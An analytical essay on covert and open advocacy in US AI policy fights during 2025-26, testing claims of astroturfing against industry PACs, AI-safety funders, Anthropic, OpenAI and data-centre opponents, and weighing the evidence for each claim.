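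Johnston's evidence about who was behind Acutus is less direct. Only four posts on X had linked to the site, and Patrick Hynes, who runs the Republican public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written or shared two of them. Novus lists Targeted Victory, Moffatt's consulting firm, as a client. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* describes a network of former Targeted Victory staff who campaign against AI laws. Because of these connections, and because the site's AI articles resembled Leading the Future's arguments, Johnston inferred that the super PAC might be using the site.

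On its own, this chain of evidence would be weak. A firm's client list does not show what work it did for each client, and only around 15% of the articles, about 14, were about AI. Others favoured drug companies, cryptocurrency and Republican Senate candidates, which suggests that many clients could use the service. But Leading the Future's reply provided some of the missing evidence. It said that it had not known about the platform until it saw the article, that a vendor appeared to have used the platform "without our knowledge", and that it had ended the vendor's engagement. Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, quotes the statement in full.

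The site fails the voice test because it sent emails from an invented journalist and passed off generated articles as independent reporting. Leading the Future is responsible at least for hiring a vendor that used it. There is no proof that anyone in the network asked for the articles or knew how the vendor produced them. Johnston's claim that OpenAI "now appears to be funding" the site also goes further than the evidence, which is that Brockman gave money to a super PAC and a vendor to that super PAC used the site, including for other clients' causes.

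### The anonymous accounts

Build American AI has admitted a connection to two anonymous accounts on X that Lorenz and Johnston investigated together. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who worry about AI, while "John Doomer" posed as one of them. Obsolete reproduces some of Lorenz and Johnston's findings. John Doomer claimed that an AI apocalypse was less than twelve months away and boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to damage the cooling systems of data centres. It replied to a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle and the words "we don't call 911". That post appeared two weeks before an attack on Sam Altman's property, which people associated with the super PAC blamed on that kind of language.

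According to The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges*, almost all the accounts that spread this material belonged to people affiliated with Leading the Future, including Vlasto. The newsletter also names OpenAI executive Jason Kwon among those who amplified it. Sharing a post is not evidence of having commissioned it, and someone could share one of the jokes without knowing who wrote it.

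Build American AI replied that these were "parody meme accounts run by an outside vendor", according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Some of the posts do read like parody, including the one about dryer lint. But parody works only if readers recognise it, and neither account disclosed that an industry group's vendor was running it. A reader who took John Doomer at face value would have concluded that opponents of the AI industry were making violent threats.

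This is the network's clearest failure of the voice test, because the speaker was invented and the group has acknowledged the vendor. That acknowledgement doesn't establish who approved the posts. But it makes Leading the Future's explanation for Acutus less reassuring, because the network blamed a vendor twice within about six weeks for fake speakers promoting its side.

Open campaigning by the same people is different from astroturfing. In September, after an Anthropic employee's resignation brought warnings about AI to a huge audience, many critics attacked AI safety groups on X. Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 posts for *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* and found that many of the most active accounts had ties to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz or Leading the Future. Most of these ties were visible because the people and organisations posted under their own names.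 Johnston also found that commentators with no known industry connection posted heavily.

The study shows that industry figures were vocal, but not that they faked anything. Because Johnston searched for accounts that were already promoting the attacks, it also can't show how much of the wider public agreed. A sudden rise in similar posts after a major news event is weak evidence of coordination, because everyone is reacting to the same event.

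Johnston has also repeated an accusation that OpenAI "quietly astroturfed a children's safety coalition" to make its policies look more credible. If OpenAI paid for a coalition that presented itself as independent parents and hid the payment from the public, the coalition would fail the sponsor test, as Working Families for Wal-Mart did. That would also be a more direct charge against OpenAI than anything about Leading the Future. But Johnston's single sentence on the accusation is too little to support a finding against the company, because it does not say who joined the coalition, what OpenAI paid or what the members knew.

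### What polls and votes show

Build American AI claims to have public support as well as a long mailing list. Leamer told Axios that Americans find the prospect of leading in AI "deeply appealing" as they discover what the technology can do for them. That can be true even if the public dislikes the group's policies, since people may want the United States to be ahead of China and still want strict rules for AI companies. Issue One reports roughly 80% support for AI safety rules, which is a problem for a campaign for light regulation, but those supporters do not necessarily oppose federal rules.

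In June 2026, The Tech Oversight Project published a poll of voters in the congressional districts of Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, who had together drafted a bill to override some state AI laws. Majorities in both districts opposed weakening state laws on chatbot safety and catastrophic risk. In Trahan's district, two-thirds said they would hesitate to vote for someone who backed "stripping state chatbot protections".

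The poll covered only two districts, which do not represent the country, and the group that published it was campaigning against the bill. The wording may also have affected the results, since hardly anyone likes the sound of stripping protections from children. A question that offered one strong national standard in place of fifty sets of rules might well produce a majority for the other side, but it would be just as incomplete if it did not mention that Congress might fail to pass the standard. Neither question would measure whether people want to give up state laws before a federal replacement exists.

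Public opinion on data centres is clearer. In June, Transformer reported that 26% of Americans supported building AI data centres, the lowest share among 15 large economies. Polling by the news site Heatmap, which The Tech Oversight Project cites, found that support had fallen sharply over the past year among voters of every political persuasion. Also in June, 86% of voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban on data centres there.

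In the November elections, voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local contests (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures*). They approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, including five full bans and twelve partial ones. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters defeated a proposal to require reviews of certain developments, including data centres. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, counts votes for restrictions across ten states and attributes them to concerns about electricity costs, local control and the speed of construction.

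| Bans approved in November 2026 | Full | Partial |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 3 | 8 |
| Kansas | 0 | 3 |
| California | 1 | 0 |
| Florida | 1 | 0 |
| Maine | 0 | 1 |

Ohio and Kansas, where 14 of the 17 bans passed, were two of the three states where Build American AI had chosen to begin its data centre campaign. The bans there are hard to reconcile with a claim of broad local support, but they don't prove that the campaign failed. The group may have picked those states because opposition was strong, and it was also preparing for state legislative sessions in 2027.

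Local ballot measures are not a random sample, because they tend to appear where residents have already organised against a project. A town that welcomes a data centre has little reason to vote on banning one. These votes also didn't test the industry's more careful argument, that people will accept data centres if companies pay their own costs and communities have a choice. Someone could agree with that and still vote for a ban because they don't trust the company to pay.

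Data centres also have some real support outside the industry. Labour unions opposed restrictions in several states and helped defeat bills in Illinois, Colorado, Maine and Pennsylvania. The House Energy and Commerce Committee suspected China of fuelling the opposition to data centres and asked the White House to investigate. Foreign accounts could not have cast the ballots, even if they had spread some of the arguments.

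The low priority that voters gave AI in the earlier Blue Rose survey may be out of date. Johnston cites later Blue Rose polling suggesting that the issue gained more prominence in one week of September than in the previous year. Support for data centres, at least, fell as people became more familiar with them, although Build American AI had predicted that the public would warm to AI as people learned more about it.

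## The same tests applied to AI safety advocacy

Two years before Leading the Future existed, Marc Andreessen, now one of its largest donors, accused AI safety advocates of giving cover to business interests. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he called the alarm about AI a moral panic and argued that a few companies stood to profit from it, an argument he took from an older theory of regulation.

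### Bootleggers and Baptists

In the 1970s the economist Bruce Yandle reviewed proposed regulations for the federal government. He expected the affected industries to welcome his efforts to cut costs, but some were afraid he would succeed. Yandle's 1983 *Bootleggers and Baptists* explains why, using the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws because they disapprove of drinking. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support the laws because Sunday closing shuts down their legal competition for a day. Politicians can pass the law in the name of morality, and regulators like it because it is easy to administer. The bootleggers don't have to pay or even meet the Baptists.

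In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI could destroy humanity, and the bootleggers are chief executives who want regulation to protect them from start-ups and free open-source models. He thinks the bootleggers usually win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act. Congress passed it after the 2008 financial crisis to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", and he says it left those banks much larger. He also says that anyone who receives a salary or grants "to foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger.

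That last step stretches the theory, because Yandle's bootleggers profit from the rule itself, and a researcher living on grants has no AI product to protect from competitors. The researcher may have a financial reason to keep warning about AI, but anyone paid to hold an opinion has a similar incentive, including an investor in AI start-ups. The writer Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of the essay, followed one of the links that Andreessen offered as evidence of people paid to attack AI. It led to Stanford researchers studying AI's benefits as well as its dangers.

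The theory describes regulatory capture and holds even if everyone is open about what they want. It would describe astroturfing only if the bootleggers secretly paid the Baptists, which is the covert subsidy Lyon and Maxwell modelled.

### Whether Anthropic gains from the rules it backs

In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reports that Sacks also held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups.

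A week later Anthropic's chief executive replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He said the company preferred a single federal standard but would not wait for Congress. It had therefore supported SB 53, a California law that makes the largest AI developers publish their safety procedures. The law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and Amodei said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. An analysis by the California State Assembly confirms the threshold and calls the bill "very light-touch".

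A small start-up has no duties under SB 53, while Anthropic does, which is a good answer to the charge that the law protects Anthropic from small rivals. The answer is weaker for companies just over the law's threshold. If compliance cost every covered developer $5 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 1% of it on compliance. Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August 2026, would spend less than 0.01%.

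Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults*, also notes that start-ups dispute whether revenue exemptions spare them the burden. One possible reason is that rules that make a larger developer's model more expensive or delay its release would also affect start-ups that build on it.

Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026. Amodei, responding to related criticism from the investor Gavin Baker, wrote on X that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow down the leading companies and favour smaller ones, and that he wanted rules that leave room for models whose weights anyone can download. Sacks then objected that an AI regulator would be a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers. He predicted long queues of models awaiting approval while China carried on without such constraints. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's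 Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, sided mostly with Amodei. He argued that big restaurant chains probably find food safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, but that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off with the rules.

Sacks has a better case against Anthropic's newer proposals than against SB 53. By July 2026 the company wanted independent evaluation of the most dangerous models and a way for governments to slow or block their release. A large developer can survive a delay that might ruin a smaller competitor. Anthropic also supports measures against distillation, in which a rival trains a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. It cites national security, but the measures would also protect its own products.

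None of this shows that Anthropic is insincere, since a company can believe in a rule and also profit from it. Anthropic was also the only major AI company to back SB 53 openly, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

### Open Philanthropy's money in Washington

Complaints about secret influence have mostly concerned a different funder, Open Philanthropy, which distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife. In October 2023, Politico reported that it was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) described this as covert influence. Three senators were helping Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, lead the work on AI legislation, and each had one of these fellows. Senator Richard Blumenthal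 had one who came straight from OpenAI.

The critics in 2023 feared the fellows would steer Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict technology companies immediately. Sacks now accuses the same funder of creating demand for regulation. It is hard for both to be right about whether the funding encouraged or discouraged regulation.

One programme, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy. In 2023 it received $11.8 million from Good Ventures, another organisation that Moskovitz and his wife run. These figures come from the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and it includes many people worried about AI. Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans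 in Congress and six with Democrats. One worked for Senator Jim Banks, who introduced a bill giving American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips, a cause close to the export controls that many effective altruists favour. Banks's office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill.

Horizon says that it takes no policy positions, does not select fellows for their ideology and leaves their work to the offices that host them. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight still sees a conflict of interest when fellows work on policies that matter to their funders.

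Stretton's objection would stand even if every voter knew about the money. The programme does fairly well on the sponsor test. Open Philanthropy publishes many of its grants, Horizon publishes profiles of its fellows, and a senator knows where a fellow came from, though a voter reading about the senator's bill probably doesn't. Horizon has also received millions of dollars through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on money from wealthy donors and so makes the original source harder to trace. But the fellows work as congressional staff and don't pose as concerned constituents, so this is a dispute about conflicts of interest rather than astroturfing.

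### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 Sacks went further, claiming that wealthy donors had manufactured the American public's distrust of AI. He called their network the "Doomer Industrial Complex" and put its funding at $1 billion. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) traces the figure to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who had mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with catastrophic AI risk. Much of their money came from a few people, including Moskovitz, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the crypto exchange FTX. Weiss-Blatt concluded that the movement was "top down", not grassroots.

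The accusation is stronger because Moskovitz and Tallinn were also early investors in Anthropic. In *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Crozier (2026) made a similar charge about organisations that warn of AI's dangers.

Sacks's evidence that the money changed public opinion is weak. He pointed to a survey in which 83% of people in China thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States, but the two countries differ in far more than their AI safety charities. The $1 billion covers research on AI risk as well as publicity, and Open Philanthropy has funded technical safety research at OpenAI and Anthropic. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that people mostly worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, not the donors' extinction scenarios. If the donations had shaped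 public opinion, more people would presumably share the donors' worries. Open Philanthropy replied that leaders across the political spectrum share its concern about AI's risks, and that it supports nonpartisan work to manage them.

Weiss-Blatt's point about the number of organisations is harder to dismiss. A lawmaker who hears from twenty groups may count twenty independent judgements, even if one donor pays for most of them. The effect resembles that of the different stamps and envelopes that Lyon and Maxwell's consultant used for letters, although these groups are real and may have reached their views before they applied for money. The groups can reduce the problem by naming their funders whenever they speak. Transformer did this when it covered a declaration on AI signed by faith groups, unions and civil society organisations, telling readers that the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety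 group, had organised the declaration and also funds Transformer's publisher. That funding is also relevant when judging Transformer's investigations of the industry.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025, OpenAI used subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, to try to find out who was funding some of its critics. It sent them to several nonprofits, including Encode and The Midas Project, during a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, one of its founders, sought to stop it from restructuring as a more conventional business.

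Jason Kwon of OpenAI publicly defended the demands that October. He said Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side and several groups had begun opposing the restructuring after Musk sued, which raised questions about who funded them and whether they were coordinating. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, answered that Musk did not fund the group. He said he might have accepted a request limited to Encode's funders and its contacts with Musk. But a sheriff's deputy had also come to his home with a demand for his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Encode was campaigning for SB 53 at the time. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project also denied that Musk funded his group, and said OpenAI wanted to know which journalists and congressional offices it had talked to about the restructuring.

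Asking a campaign group who funds it reasonably applies the sponsor test, and a court can compel the group to name funders that tax law does not require it to disclose. Calvin's messages to legislators would have revealed Encode's lobbying strategy, but probably little about who paid for it. OpenAI's subpoenas show only its suspicion and are not evidence that Musk secretly funded either group.

### Public First

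The safety side's nearest equivalent to Leading the Future is Public First. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded its central nonprofit, the 501(c)(4) Public First Action. Its three super PACs are Defending Our Values, for Republicans; Jobs and Democracy, for Democrats; and Public First, for both. By the end of June 2026, the group had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

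Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 but barred the group from using it to influence federal elections. Many news outlets reported or assumed that the money would help pay for election advertising. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* recounts that neither organisation disclosed the restriction until a reporter asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors, and Anthropic then revealed it.

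The silence helped Public First because its candidates seemed to have the backing of one of the world's richest AI companies. It also misled anyone who thought they knew who was paying for the advertisements. The super PACs had spent $3.48 million by then, and their filings listed only one contribution, $50,000 from Public First Action itself.

Disclosure has improved since. In May, Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC, which can spend it for or against candidates, and the gift appeared in the PAC's July filing, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). When Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million for the nonprofit that month, it said in the same announcement that neither that gift nor its earlier one could be used to influence the election of any candidate.

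The restriction separates Anthropic from the election campaign less than it appears to. Election work must not be the main activity of a 501(c)(4), which is usually interpreted to mean that it must stay below half of the group's spending. If Public First Action spends Anthropic's $40 million on public education, it can spend almost $40 million from other donors on elections and stay within that limit. According to Transformer, the real limit may be stricter. The boundary between the two kinds of spending is also vague. One Public First Action advertisement said that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked voters to urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards". Because it did not tell anyone how to vote, it could count as education.

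Most of the other donors remain unknown. Anthropic and Amodei account for about $21 million of what the group had raised by the end of June. Voters can trace a Think Big advertisement to Andreessen and the Brockmans, but they may be able to trace one from Jobs and Democracy only to Public First Action, whose best-known donor did not pay for it. Public First therefore does worse on the sponsor test than Leading the Future's super PACs, and about as badly as Build American AI. By late June, super PACs that favour AI safety rules had spent nearly $28 million on elections and their opponents $22 million, according to a Transformer count that Fortune (2026) cites.

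The two networks look much alike on the purpose test. Public First's Texas advertisements did not mention AI, and American Mission's usually didn't either. Public First's broader message was that its candidates would stand up to corporate AI interests. But two of the Texans it supported, Colin Allred and the Republican Alexandra Mealer, had almost no public record on AI. Public First told Transformer that both had expressed "strong views" in private.

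The message also leaves out that Public First's largest known backer is an AI company, Anthropic. Campaign Legal Center counts Anthropic among the "Big AI" donors who gave a total of more than $180 million to super PACs and dark money groups before the midterms. A group can take Anthropic's money and still want strict rules for AI companies, since Anthropic itself calls for some. But a voter looking for a candidate who will resist the AI industry would want to know that part of the industry was helping pay for the campaign.

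Public First is more direct about its aims in some of its work. In July 2026 the nonprofit announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

### Influencers, volunteers and technology workers

AI safety groups have also turned to social media. In summer 2026 Celia Ford reported for Transformer on an "influencer bootcamp" and asked whether TikTok creators could make existential risk (the danger of human extinction or something comparably bad) a mainstream concern. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* lists her article as "Plz Don't Kill Us". Teaching people to make videos about something they already believe is ordinary campaigning. If an organiser also paid for the videos or wrote the lines, and viewers couldn't tell, the campaign would fail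 the voice test for the same reason Build American AI's parent influencers did.

Andreessen, Sacks and Weiss-Blatt accuse real people of taking money from interested donors. None of them has identified a fake persona on the safety side like Michael Chen, the invented reporter, or John Doomer, the invented extremist. This is some evidence that there are none, because the safety movement has determined critics, including a former White House adviser. The evidence would be stronger if equally skilled investigators had searched both sides. The people who exposed Acutus and the anonymous accounts were mostly critics of the industry, and they had little reason to look for fakes among their allies.

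PauseAI, which relies heavily on volunteers, is open about wanting to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. It does less well on the support test. In its article describing Chen's approach, PauseAI said that public support for a pause was growing. It cited an American survey in which 64% wanted superhuman AI delayed until proven safe or never built, and a 2023 British survey in which 74% wanted to stop AI from quickly reaching superhuman abilities. Two surveys that asked different questions in different countries can't show that support is growing, and someone who wants proof of safety before superhuman AI is built does not necessarily want to stop development today.

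OpenAI employees promised the Guardrails Alliance more than $200,000, opposing their own company's president at some risk to their careers. That is better evidence of conviction than a petition signature. But the sum is small compared with Anthropic's $40 million, and employees of one AI company are not a representative sample of the public.

### Claims that foreigners run the data centre opposition

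The industry's allies have identified some fake local voices, but not among AI safety groups. A Facebook page called "Indiana Life", with 44,000 followers, repeatedly warned that data centres would harm the state, and "Kansas Life" did the same for Kansas. Both operated from Bangladesh, according to Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim*. Such pages fail the voice test if they lead readers to think that locals run them.

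The pro-AI groups that collected the examples blamed China and its proxies for the posts, but admitted that they couldn't say how many came from China. An account in Bangladesh might belong to a Chinese influence campaign, or to someone who earns advertising money by posting whatever makes Americans angry. Several of the posts the groups listed repeated real news, including a New York Times report about homes near a Meta data centre in Georgia.

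Another version of the theory is that European money is behind the opposition to data centres. *Stop Foreign Interests from Stealing America's AI Future*, a column in the Washington Examiner, cites an American Energy Institute report that traced $39 million from European billionaires and foundations to activist groups opposing data centres. The column calls this a "manufactured opposition campaign". But one of the groups it names as a channel for foreign money is the Sierra Club, which runs many campaigns at once. A grant to the Sierra Club may not be for fighting data centres, and it doesn't prove that the residents who turn up at a planning meeting are insincere.

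Elena Schlossberg, who campaigns against data centres in Northern Virginia, told Axios that she knew the opposition was organic because people all over the country kept asking her for help. In a Gallup survey in May 2026, 71% of Americans opposed building data centres in their communities. Transformer cites Futurism's count of at least 37 demonstrators arrested at data centre protests in 2026. Many opponents of data centres are not part of the AI safety movement. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who reported on local activists in Wisconsin and Michigan, concluded that "AI populism is more about populism than about AI".
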